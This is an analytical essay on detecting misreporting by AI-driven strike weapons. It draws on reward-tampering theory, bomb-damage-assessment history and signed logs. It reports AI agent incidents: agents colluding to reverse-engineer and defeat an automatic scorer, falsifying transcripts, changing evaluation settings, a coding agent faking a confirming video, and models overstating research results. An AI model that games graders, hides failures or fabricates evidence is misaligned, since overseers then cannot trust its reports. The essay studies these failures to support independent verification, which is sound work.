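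Their main theorem compares a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't truly best with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof relies mainly on the fact that apparent performance minus true performance always equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. A policy that looks better while doing worse has a larger difference, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Smoke and a bad radio link would violate that assumption, but the equation still holds for the three drones.

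In one example, an AI agent installs software and can suppress error messages, and a person sees only the log. If the log contains no message about a component, the agent may have skipped it, or tried, failed and hidden the error. If the person thinks hiding is unlikely, training teaches the agent to hide errors. In small simulations with an artificial evaluator, the agent switched between hiding errors and installing openly exactly where the theory predicted. The silence after a drone's link breaks is ambiguous in much the same way, and a commander who takes it as a sign of success rewards whatever caused it.

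In another example, a policy learns to hide bad outcomes caused by luck. This is a problem for weapons because software that conceals dud warheads will outscore software that reports them, even though the software didn't cause the duds.

An evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge its performance correctly. A commander who knew that C disguises 80% of its failures could correct its score and rank it last, but couldn't get that figure from C's reports alone. Lang and colleagues tried a learning method that accounts for what the evaluator can't see. It found the truly best policy in three of four small cases, once by luck. It failed in the fourth because a clean success looked identical to a success with its error messages suppressed, so the feedback couldn't distinguish them.

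Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions, so their theory excludes systems that report their own results to people. A drone that sends the status message "destroyed" is such a system. The message gives the drone one more way to inflate its results, so the theory probably understates the problem for weapons.

### What the software can influence

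The means to misreport range from ordinary control of a camera to write access to the records.

Any drone that plans its own approach chooses its viewpoint, so it can make a launcher look more damaged by filming only the burnt side. The drone would have transmitted nothing false, and a forensic check would find every frame genuine. Everitt and colleagues offer a usable criterion for such cases, which is that influence over the observations becomes tampering when it goes beyond the range of variation that the designers intended. Some influence is unavoidable because a camera has to turn. But the criterion works only if the designers wrote the range down, for instance by requiring a drone that survives to film the target from each side.

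The software may also decide when to stop observing. Suppose a surviving launcher has a 10% chance each minute of showing a sign of life, such as a crew member climbing aboard. A drone that drops a bomb and stays for ten minutes will see the sign about 65% of the time. If it leaves after one minute, it will miss the sign 90% of the time and can then truthfully report that it saw no movement. A one-way drone has a more limited choice, which is when to send its last frame.

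Biased labels go further, because they put a false statement into the record. Software that labels its own pictures can label smoke as a secondary explosion, or report 93% confidence in a match when the evidence supports only 70%. A reviewer can catch this if the pictures survive. With a one-way drone, only the pictures it transmitted survive.

Altering logs takes the most access, because the software has to change a position, time or aim point after recording it and make the same change in every copy. An investigator can sometimes rule this out from the design. For example, a drone that transmits each reading as it occurs can't later change the ground station's copy, though it could have sent a false reading in the first place.

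This order reflects how much access each method needs and is little guide to how much harm it does. Secure logs don't prevent a drone from pointing its camera away. A training algorithm is also most likely to find the viewpoint and early stopping methods, since it already adjusts steering and camera control. An investigator who asks only whether the drone could have edited its files may correctly conclude that it couldn't, and miss the more plausible routes.

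### Before a veto or a recall

The same two questions apply to the target-confirmation feed. Suppose training gives the drone one point for each reported kill and nothing for a flight that the operator stops. The drone has found an object that could be a launcher or a farm lorry. A candid feed would win approval 40% of the time, and a feed that makes the object look more like a launcher would win it 80% of the time. If 90% of approved strikes end in a reported kill, the drone earns an average of 0.36 points a flight with the candid feed and 0.72 with the misleading one. These scores don't depend on what the object really is, unless somebody checks afterwards and takes the point away for a wrong target.

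Besides choosing which frames to send, the flattering drone can choose when to send them. If the strike goes ahead unless the operator objects, a drone that presents its target four seconds before impact will face few objections. If the drone needs a positive yes, the same delay costs it the strike. A veto arrangement therefore creates an incentive to show the operator things late, and an approval arrangement doesn't, although both leave the incentive to show things in a good light. (A reward that gave credit for a justified veto would change the sum.)

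A low veto rate may therefore mean either that the drone finds good targets or that it has learned to make bad ones look acceptable.

Recalls put similar selection pressure on whole versions of the software. Commanders withdraw a version when they notice it failing, so after several rounds the versions still in service are those that work well and those, like C, whose failures went unnoticed. This can happen even if no reward in training depended on a recall. When an agent does learn from reward, Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering if the agent prevents an update to its reward function, since a correction can lower the reward it would otherwise collect.

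### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

The most extensive evidence comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

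In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents had a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make their results look legitimate because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. An investigator therefore can't assume that a system will try to defeat only the checks it actually faces.

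About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. The sample covered only agents that had used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so the figure isn't a rate for agents in general. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools that it called often unreliable. OpenAI stated in its own technical report that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors received. The two accounts may describe different records. If both are right, the agents had a reason to falsify their history and some means of doing it, but couldn't change the copy that the graders and monitors received.

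OpenAI's report is also the best available evidence of where the reason to misreport came from. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program it wasn't supposed to see. It gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the incident and found that this general kind of cheating had risen as training went on. The same mechanism favoured version C, except that here a training algorithm, rather than the army, did the selecting.

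The pressure was greatest on tasks that agents couldn't solve honestly. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. The nearest equivalent for a weapon is a bunker that its warhead can't penetrate. The weapon can score against that target only by reporting a success that didn't happen, so an average over easy targets could miss false reporting entirely.

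*AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a further episode on July 19, in which five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. Everitt and colleagues would class changing the settings as interference with the scoring process, the more drastic of the two problems they describe. Such interference has now occurred among agents that work on the same network as their evaluators.

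These incidents were not designed to isolate a cause, but OpenAI later ran a more controlled comparison, using a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. When OpenAI used the software wrapper and instructions of its public ChatGPT product instead of the bare research set-up, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. METR's results for o3 varied just as sharply from task to task. The tendency to cheat depends heavily on the task and the surroundings, so finding no cheating in one configuration of a weapon's software is weak evidence that another configuration won't cheat.

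Agents can also overstate their results without tampering with the measurements. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. Epoch could tell because it measured the gain itself, but a reader who had only the write-ups would have received a false success report.

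The closest parallel to strike footage is a small case from software development. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and said that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, and the agent produced a convincing one in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and discovered that the agent had faked the video, using an artificial browser set up to show the fault. This single anecdote doesn't show how often such fabrication happens, but here a request for stronger evidence led to a more convincing fake because the agent under suspicion also produced the evidence.

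Nor are these problems peculiar to OpenAI. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Which weapons the test clears

None of these agents resembles the weapons now in service. As far as public descriptions show, most such weapons combine a narrow perception model, which separates targets from background, with fixed code that flies the dive and writes the report. The perception model learned from labelled images and has never been rewarded for a kill. The reporting code follows rules an engineer wrote. In the 2021 revision of their paper, Everitt and colleagues wrote that the learning agents of the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. That is no longer true of agents that write software, but it still holds for narrow perception models.

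The objection holds if a weapon's makers checked the training labels against independent evidence, its reporting code does not change in response to scores, and its buyer chose it for results that someone else had verified. If such a weapon reports "destroyed" and the launcher is intact, the cause is almost certainly error or enemy action. Looking for tampering would waste time the investigator could spend examining the fuze.

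The sceptic's argument fails if any of those conditions no longer holds, even if the software stays simple. Fixed code doesn't prevent misreporting when a buyer chooses among several fixed programs by their reported kills. A narrow perception model can become biased towards reporting success if it is retrained on its own reports. In both cases a person or process outside the weapon does the optimising, but the sceptic has looked for it only inside the weapon.

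A company might build mission software on a general-purpose language model, let the model plan the approach and write the strike report, and never train it on strikes. The company would then have no reward specification to show an investigator. The model may still have learned from coding tasks with flawed graders that results that only look right are rewarded as much as correct ones. OpenAI's agents carried habits from training into tests they had never seen. No public evidence shows whether such a habit would carry over from software to weapons, but the buyer can't rule it out by pointing to its own clean training data.

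| Design | Reason to misreport | Means | What to examine first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed code and a perception model with checked labels, bought on verified results | None | Very little | Fuze, software rules and enemy decoys |
| The same weapon, bought on reported kills | Yes, through the buyer | Whatever differs between the competing versions | Defaults that turn an unknown result into a success |
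| Perception model retrained on the weapon's own reports | Yes, through the labels | Biased labels | Whether smoke and lost links now count as kills |
| Approach planner trained in a simulator on true outcomes | None from training, though later selection on reports can add one | Viewpoint and early stopping | How the buyer compared versions |
| Approach planner trained on video or operator approval | Yes | Viewpoint, early stopping and choice of frames | Footage from angles that the drone didn't choose |
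| Language-model agent that plans the mission and writes the report | Possibly, from its general training | Potentially all of those above, and altered logs if it can write to them | What the agent can write to, and how it reports on impossible targets |

A weapon can move from the top row to a lower one without any change to its hardware. Retraining it once on last month's strike reports would be enough, so an investigator has to ask both questions again after every software update.

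## Choosing evidence the weapon cannot influence

If a weapon's software has both a reason and the means to misreport, more data from the same weapon won't show whether it hit anything. The investigator needs an independent source, meaning evidence whose sensor, data path, cueing and analyst the weapon cannot influence. (To cue a sensor is to tell it where and when to look.) Five questions help to decide whether a source qualifies:

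1. Is it a different sensor? Smoke that hides a launcher from one camera hides it from another of the same kind, but perhaps not from a radar.
2. Is it on a different platform? A weapon chooses where its own sensors point, and a one-way drone destroys them on impact.
3. Does the data take a different path? If two feeds pass through one ground station, a single bad rule there can corrupt both.
4. Does the analyst have no stake in the result? A unit that earns credit for kills shouldn't be the one that counts them.
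5. Did something other than the weapon cue it? A satellite pointed at the weapon's coordinates can only check the place the weapon chose.

A source that fails one of these tests can still be useful if neither the weapon nor a fault they share could change the result. Even a source that passes all five can be wrong, because an enemy can fool a satellite as well as a drone.

### Grading the usual sources

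| Source | Different sensor | Different platform | Different data path | Analyst without a stake | Cued by something else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second drone of the same type | No | Yes, but with the same software | Usually not | Usually not | Usually not |
| Reconnaissance drone | Often | Yes | Sometimes | If another unit reads the video | If it was already watching |
| Satellite imagery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Often not |
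| Intercepted enemy messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | If the listening began before the strike |
| Ground inspection | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the inspectors come from outside the unit | Often not |
| Outside casualty recorders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as regards the weapon's score | Yes |

Satellite imagery does well except on cueing, which is fairly easy to improve. The analyst can ask for an image of the whole search area instead of one point, and count the launchers in it before reading the drone's report. Intercepts can reveal things that cameras can't. If a launcher's crew radios for a new fire-control computer, the strike probably did functional damage, even if the vehicle looks intact from above. But the crew may know that somebody is listening and send a false request.

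External casualty recorders, such as Airwars, collect reports of deaths and injuries from relatives, hospitals and local media. They can rarely tell whether a launcher still works, but they can discover that the target was wrong because they start from the people a strike hit rather than from the intended target.

Shabibi recounts a case from the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Most of the American surveillance was focused on his compound. Project Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from an olive press when helicopters fired on them. The attack killed both friends and took off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second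 review, which it opened after NPR investigated.

A survivor also has a stake, so his account alone doesn't settle the matter. But the software that picked out the vehicle didn't influence what he said, and no one could claim the same for the military's own video of the target. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026. Outside casualty recorders may therefore establish who died years before anyone can determine what chose the target.

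### What a second source is worth

Suppose again that 60% of strikes destroy the launcher. The drone reports "destroyed" after 95% of its successes and 30% of its failures. Over 100 strikes it sends 57 true "destroyed" reports and 12 false ones, so a "destroyed" report raises the chance that the launcher is gone from 60% to 57/69, or 83%.

A second, independent source could be a satellite image, read by an analyst elsewhere who doesn't know what the drone reported. If the analyst sees a kill in 80% of real kills and 10% of failures, the analyst will confirm, on average, 45.6 of the drone's 57 true reports and 1.2 of its 12 false ones. When both sources indicate a kill, the chance that it is real is 45.6/46.8, or 97%, which is enough for CONFIRMED.

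But suppose the drone reports "destroyed" after every strike. Its report is then worthless, and the satellite image is the only evidence. The image indicates a kill after 48 of the 60 successes and 4 of the 40 failures, so the true figure is 48/52, or 92%, which is only PROBABLE. The commander receives the same two messages in both cases. If the decision requires CONFIRMED, the commander should use a second source that is independent of both the drone and the image. If two such sources with these error rates both indicated a kill, the figure would be 99% without the drone's report.

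The mistake is much larger when the sources disagree. If the drone reports "destroyed" but the analyst sees a working launcher, a commander who trusts the drone's supposed error rates will calculate a 51% chance that the launcher is destroyed. If the drone always reports "destroyed", the true chance is 25%. The commander's estimate is then 26 percentage points too high, compared with five when the analyst agrees with the drone.

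These calculations multiply the two sources' error rates, which is valid only if the sources err independently. That means that once we know whether the launcher was destroyed, learning one source's report must not help us predict the other's. A companion drone that runs the same software might have the same error rates as the satellite analyst and still violate this condition. It would wrongly report a kill in 4 of the 40 failures, but all four might be among the 12 that fooled the first drone. If so, when both drones report a kill, the chance that the launcher is gone is 45.6/49.6, or 92%, which is no better than with the companion's report alone. A commander who assumed independence would still calculate 97%.

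### What British bomber crews reported

Reports made in good faith also need independent checks. In 1941, British bomber crews attacked German targets at night and reported on their return whether they had found their targets. Some aircraft carried cameras, and David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, compared more than 600 of their photographs from June and July with the crews' reports.

The Butt Report of August 1941 concluded that only one in three aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports but one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial area. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. A commander who applied the overall figure to a raid on the Ruhr would have overestimated the number of aircraft that came within five miles by a factor of more than three. A drone's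 reports likewise need a separate error rate for hard targets.

Judged by the five questions, this evidence was only partly independent, because the camera flew on the same aircraft as the crew. But it was a different sensor, and the crew's beliefs about where they were couldn't change what it recorded. The analysis also came from outside the air force, whereas the scientists inside each air force command answered to that command's chief. The Royal Air Force's *Operational Research in the R.A.F* describes a small group of economists and statisticians who worked for Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser. Lindemann prompted Butt's inquiry.

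Charles Portal, the head of the air force, objected to the method. The crews had probably taken many of the photographs too long after releasing the bombs, and even Lindemann admitted that conditions that summer had been poor. These were fair points, but the air force's own evidence since 1940 had also suggested that many bombs were missing their targets. Postwar studies found that 49% of the bombs Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 had fallen in open country.

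Crews' reports remained unreliable even after everyone knew about the problem. *The Offensive at Risk*, part of the Government of Canada's official history of the country's air force, describes a raid on Mannheim in May 1942. Many crews were "most definite" that they had reached the town, and some described recognising the river. Photographs showed that nearly the whole force had bombed forest fires, and possibly decoy fires. A month earlier, bombers had destroyed 70% of the old town of Rostock, and photographs from the last raid showed the Heinkel aircraft factory there. The factory was back to full production within three days. Photographs could show where bombs had fallen even when crews were wrong, but not how long the factory would be out of action.

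### Counting Iraqi tanks in 1991

The best-documented dispute over who should count destroyed targets comes from the 1991 Gulf War. A US-led coalition bombed the Iraqi army in and around Kuwait for 38 days before its ground troops attacked. It planned to destroy half of the army's tanks, armoured carriers and artillery from the air first, so the date of the ground war depended partly on how many had been counted as destroyed. Frostic (1994), in *Air Campaign Against the Iraqi Army in the Kuwaiti Theater of Operations*, notes that the ground commands were responsible for the count, while the air command owned most of the means to carry it out.

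Both sides had a stake in the count. The air command wanted credit for what its pilots had destroyed, and the army's soldiers would have to fight any tank wrongly counted as destroyed. The historians have loyalties too. Frostic wrote for the US Air Force, and Andrews, who wrote *Airpower against an Army* (1998), was an Air Force officer who had flown F-16s in the war.

On 29 and 30 January, aircraft made their heaviest attacks of the war on the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. On 31 January the army command estimated that the Guard was still at 99% strength. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander, had already complained that vehicles had to be "on their backs like cockroaches" before intelligence staff would count them. On 1 February, pilots flew A-10 attack aircraft over the Guard's Tawakalna Division at about 2,000 feet to look for themselves, and judged it to be at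 half strength or less.

The army then agreed to count kills that A-10 pilots claimed, kills by laser-guided bombs that an army liaison officer had verified on cockpit video, and kills that photographs confirmed. F-16s flew more sorties against the Iraqi army than any other aircraft but received no credit. By 4 February the army's estimate for the Tawakalna was down to 59%. Andrews suggests that without the rule change, the army might not have recorded 50% destruction until the hundredth day of the war.

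The army trusted A-10 pilots because they flew in pairs, stayed longer over the target and trained to support ground troops. Andrews replies that nearly all the aircraft flew in formation, and that the F-16s that patrolled as scouts stayed two or three times as long. The cockpit video was better evidence than a pilot's memory, but the heat of the explosion flooded the infrared picture and could hide where the bomb had landed. A drone's last frames have the same weakness. Frostic adds that even with pictures, a near miss could look like a kill.

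In mid-February the Defense Intelligence Agency reviewed photographs of the whole Tawakalna area, and the estimate of the division's strength rose from 49% to 74%. Estimates for the other two heavy Guard divisions fell slightly, to 88% and 74%. The army responded by counting only a third of A-10 claims and half of those for F-111 laser-guided bombs. A flat discount like this can bring a total closer to the truth, but it treats a burning tank and a plywood decoy alike, and it can't correct overestimates and underestimates at the same time.

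The agencies in Washington disagreed even more widely. According to Frostic, the CIA told the President on 21 February that it could validate only one in eight of the kills the army had counted. *CIA's Iraqi Damage Estimate Is Lower*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported during the war that the CIA put losses of tanks and artillery in Kuwait at 10 to 15%, against the Pentagon's 35%.

The air command's staff replied that photographs reveal only catastrophic kills. Timperlake (2025), in *The Fog of War Never Lifts*, an opinion piece by a former fighter pilot who worked on wartime communications for the White House, recalls that analysts counted a tank only if the explosion had thrown off its turret. A tank whose crew was dead inside could look untouched. This objection is serious because the army's earlier figure implied that the Tawakalna had lost 51% of its strength, while the photographs indicated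 26%, and both could be right if photographs missed about half of the real kills. But the objection shows only that the photographs set a lower limit, not that the pilots' claims were accurate.

### What the postwar surveys found

*Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, describes a postwar survey in which Army specialists examined 163 tanks that the Iraqis had left behind. The Iraqis had themselves blown up or abandoned intact 78 of them. The other 85 had taken 145 hits, of which the specialists attributed only 28 to weapons from aircraft. The specialists examined only the tanks they could find, so the sample can't provide a reliable rate.

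The CIA's method partly avoids the problem of tanks that only look intact. Analysts used aerial photographs to find vehicles that had never moved from their positions to the ground fighting, and counted all of them as losses to air attack, whether or not they looked damaged. By this measure, aircraft had destroyed 1,135 of 2,665 tanks in 12 divisions, or 43%. GAO warns that this may be too high because some vehicles had broken down or lost their crews.

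Frostic reproduces the official count from 23 February, the day before the ground war began, so readers can compare the two division by division.

| Iraqi force | Tanks lost by the official count | Tanks lost to aircraft by the CIA's postwar estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hammurabi (Republican Guard) | 31% | 13% |
| Medinah (Republican Guard) | 57% | 23% |
| Tawakalna (Republican Guard) | 50% | 30% |
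| Nine regular armoured and mechanised divisions | 32% | 48% |
| All twelve divisions | 36% | 43% |

The two sets of figures start from slightly different numbers of tanks, but they clearly differ on where the losses fell. The official total was a little lower than the CIA's, yet the official count credited aircraft with roughly twice as many tank losses in the Guard and fewer in the regular army. A commander who checked only the total would have been reassured, and would have sent soldiers against a Guard much stronger than the count indicated. Desertion may explain some of the difference for the regular divisions, because the CIA counted abandoned tanks as kills. It can't explain the difference for the Guard, because removing abandoned tanks would lower the CIA's estimate further.

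The surveys never produced a full account. Andrews describes teams that went to Kuwait to establish what had killed each tank. Some tanks had taken several fatal hits, an unknown number were gone before the teams could inspect them, and unexploded bombs and poor transport kept the teams out of many areas. The CIA and DIA also disagreed about how many tanks Iraq had in and around Kuwait before the war; one estimated 2,655 and the other 3,475. Timperlake's figure, that the coalition destroyed 86% of Iraq's tanks, combines those destroyed by aircraft and by ground forces, so it can't confirm the pilots' claims.

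The counting rules also changed which targets the coalition attacked. On 12 February Schwarzkopf stopped attacks on units already below half strength. Since only A-10s and aircraft with laser-guided bombs could lower the official figures, planners gave them the priority targets and sent other aircraft against weakened units. A-10s are slow, and planners now sent them about 70 miles behind the front to attack the Medinah Division. On 15 February Iraqi defences shot down two of them there, killing one pilot, and badly damaged the aircraft of the wing commander, David Sawyer. He flew home over F-16s bombing targets only 15 miles inside enemy territory and remarked that the arrangement made no sense, although it did make sense as a way to improve the count. Any rule about acceptable evidence will affect the choice of targets in some similar way.

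### Hits that the bombing unit scored itself

The Air Force said after the war that 80% of the bombs dropped by its F-117 stealth bombers had hit their targets. GAO checked the 1,677 reported hits in the F-117 wing's own database and found that 535, or 32%, lacked supporting video or conflicted with other data. There was no video for 96 of them, and for 69 more the tape was faulty or did not show the impact. A miss distance was recorded for 360 reported hits, in one case about 540 feet, and 49 had remarks such as "Dud wpn" or "Hit on wrong bunker". Some hits had more than one of these problems.

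In peacetime training, the same wing scored any bomb without video as a miss. During the war it accepted the pilot's word, reasoning that the F-117 had proved so accurate. This was circular, because the evidence of accuracy included hits the wing had credited without video. GAO could only place the true hit rate between 55% and 80%. It couldn't recalculate the rate bomb by bomb, partly because the wing had recorded over some tapes.

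On the first night of the war, the wing reported hits on nine of its 15 air defence targets. Outside analysts at DIA assessed 11 of the 15 and judged that only two were damaged enough to need no further attack. A bomb can hit a building without putting it out of action, so the wing's reports weren't necessarily false. But anyone who read "hit" as "destroyed" would have badly overestimated the result. GAO also found no known case of a mobile Scud missile launcher being destroyed during the war, despite a long hunt for them. The example drone searches for the same kind of target.

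### Iran's nuclear sites

The argument about judging bomb damage from photographs resumed after US bombers attacked Iran's underground nuclear sites in June 2025. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by DIA judged that the strikes had set the nuclear programme back by only months. Timperlake accused DIA of repeating its 1991 mistake of using overhead images to judge blast effects that its analysts did not understand.

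He has a point about buried halls, since a satellite can photograph the hole in the ground but not the machines underneath. The same limit applies to his own conclusion that the bombers achieved a direct hit and eliminated a nuclear site. The images can't show whether the strikes succeeded or failed, and he offers no evidence from inside a site.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could answer much of the question, but they need Iran's permission to enter. Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported in June, a year after the strikes, that the agency had no information on the stockpile of enriched uranium. Later that month the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*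 (2026). In October he was still asking for access. Ground inspection passes all five questions here, but it can only happen if the country that was struck allows it.

The public evidence so far supports part of each side's case. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported in August that experts considered the key sites badly damaged but warned that Iran might still hold enough uranium enriched to 60% for up to ten bombs after further processing. People can therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same facts, depending on whether they ask about the buildings or the uranium. It is still unclear how long the 2025 strikes delayed the programme. New US and Israeli strikes in 2026 have made this harder to determine, because an inspector who eventually reaches a collapsed hall may not be able to tell which year's strikes destroyed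 it.

A smaller disagreement in 2026 was about repairs to Iran's nuclear sites. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* relayed a CNN report that satellite images showed repair work at Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz. In October, Grossi told the UN Security Council that there was no evidence Iran had repaired its damaged nuclear facilities, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). The two accounts are compatible if Grossi meant the three main sites. Before treating two sources as contradictory, an investigator should check that they describe the same place, date and kind of damage.

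### The cost of waiting for better evidence

Independent evidence is often slow. Even if Iran cooperated fully, recovering the buried uranium would probably take weeks or months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites*. For a mobile launcher, a delay of hours may ruin the evidence. If a satellite photographs an empty field six hours after a strike, the crew may have towed away a wreck or driven off in a working vehicle.

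The capacity to collect evidence is also limited. Andrews blames much of the trouble in 1991 on a system that relied on a few reconnaissance platforms, which could not photograph thousands of dug-in vehicles often enough. GAO had damage assessments for fewer than half of the targets in its database of air missions. Looking more closely can also get people killed, as the A-10 pilots who flew at 2,000 feet knew.

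Requiring strict evidence also leads to undercounting kills. With the satellite from the earlier example, the analyst would miss 12 of the 60 real kills in 100 strikes and wrongly accept 4 of the 40 failures. A commander who sent a second drone after every unconfirmed launcher would send 48, 12 to wrecks and 36 to launchers that still worked. If the images revealed only a third of real kills, 40 second drones would go to wrecks. Those drones would be wasted, but a commander who believed a drone that always reported "destroyed" would send no second drones and leave 40 working launchers off the target list.

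### Which strikes to check first

A check is worth making if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. To estimate that harm, the commander should start from how often such strikes fail, 40% in this example, and ignore the drone's report, because that report is in doubt. The satellite analyst recognises 90% of failures, so the image will reveal a surviving launcher after 36% of strikes. The image is therefore worth buying if the harm from wrongly writing off a working launcher is more than about three times the image's cost (1 / 0.36 is 2.8). The threshold is somewhat higher if drones are expensive, because some will be sent on second strikes against launchers that are already wrecked.

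By this rule, the strikes that most need independent evidence are those where people will soon risk their lives on the reported result, for example by driving a convoy within range of a launcher that the drone reported destroyed. Attacks on targets that the weapon will probably fail to destroy, such as deep bunkers, come next, because the target is more likely to survive and the weapon is more likely to report falsely. If it is unclear who was near the target, the commander needs evidence about those people from inspectors on the ground or outside casualty recorders, since another picture of the vehicle may not help much.

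A force that followed only this rule would never check its cheap, routine strikes, so it wouldn't learn how often the weapon misreports them. It should reserve some satellite images and reconnaissance flights for checking randomly chosen strikes, and choose those strikes only after the weapon has sent its report.

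## Making sure footage and logs are authentic

Satellites and reconnaissance flights can check only some strikes. For the rest, the commander has the weapon's own footage and logs, and must decide whether they are authentic. That word covers three separate questions:

1. Has anyone changed the file since the sensor captured it? Digital seals can answer this with near certainty.
2. Did the sensor record a real scene? Software might have passed off old frames as live ones, or somebody might have pointed the camera at a screen. Protected hardware between the lens and the seal can rule out old frames. Catching the screen takes a close look at the picture.
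3. Does the scene show what the report claims? A genuine video may show an old wreck. No seal helps with this, so it takes an analyst and, ideally, sources outside the weapon's control.

### Flags over villages the army had not taken

Recent Russian videos from Ukraine show why the questions need separate answers. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, reports in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) that since at least September 2025, Russian soldiers had been slipping into places their army didn't hold and raising flags there, exploiting the methods of analysts who map the front from such footage. The claim of control was false, even though the flags were real and nobody had to alter the video.

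In June 2026 Russian sources began using AI to insert soldiers with flags into real footage of villages, so no infiltration was needed. ISW counted at least 35 suspected cases between 1 June and 30 August: eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detection software flagged at least 10 of them as AI-altered with high confidence, and the rest are still only suspected. ISW thinks the true total is probably higher, because the software sometimes misses alterations that are obvious to a trained viewer.

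Analysts often test a disputed video by matching its landmarks to a map. These videos passed that test because they showed real villages in the correct locations. Flaws in the inserted material gave some of them away, such as a soldier of impossible height who suddenly vanished, or a flag that melted into a roof. The makers used cuts, zooms and panning to keep the soldiers on screen only briefly. Correct coordinates would help just as little in checking a drone's video of a strike, because a video of a strike on a decoy would also show a real location.

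People made these fakes, not weapons. ISW describes a grassroots effort by bloggers and some units, not a standard military practice. It suggests that certain units may have wanted to convince their leadership that they had met deadlines, or to make exaggerated claims more credible to the public. One source claimed that a senior general dismissed the commander of the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment and one of his battalion commanders after the unit published an altered video of Bilyi Kolodyaz in Kharkiv Oblast. If the first motive is right, these units had the same incentive as the drone software that wins a trial by disguising its failures.

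A Russian blogger suggested that the original of that video came from a private chat used by the unit's commander. If so, anyone with the original could have exposed the change by comparing the two files. A signed record allows much the same comparison without the original.

### How a signed record works

1. The recorder computes a hash of each frame or log entry, which is a short number calculated from the data. A common method, SHA-256, always gives 32 bytes. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
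2. The recorder signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that should never leave a protected chip. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the chip can produce it.
3. It adds the time, from a clock that the weapon's main software can't set.
4. It appends the entry to a log in which every entry contains the hash of the one before. If somebody later edits, removes or swaps an entry, the next one no longer fits.
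5. It sends the latest hash to somebody else. Without this step, a person who controlled both the log and the key could alter one entry and rebuild every entry after it.

Ordinary phones already do much of what is needed to authenticate footage. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) describe how Google's Pixel 10 makes and stores its signing keys in a separate security chip. Google certifies a key only after checking that it came from such a chip in a genuine phone running a genuine app. The phone also has a trusted clock that works offline as long as the phone stays on, which would suit a drone whose communications link has been jammed.

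*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a similar log for AI agents. The log groups entries into batches, computes one 32-byte number for each batch, and publishes that number on a public blockchain. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. It added about 48 millionths of a second per entry. The blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. For an internal audit, the researchers consider it enough to use storage that nobody can overwrite, and parties who have agreed on an auditor may find the auditor's log cheaper and simpler.

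With a one-way drone, the ground station should instead seal each frame as it arrives. A drone that logged 30 frames a second in batches of 100 could hit the ground with up to 3.3 seconds of video in an unfinished batch. At 50 metres a second, that video would cover the last 165 metres of the dive, which the assessor most wants to see. Sealing every frame would add little data, because the 30 hashes needed each second take up less than 8 kilobits.

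### When the signature is valid and the record misleads

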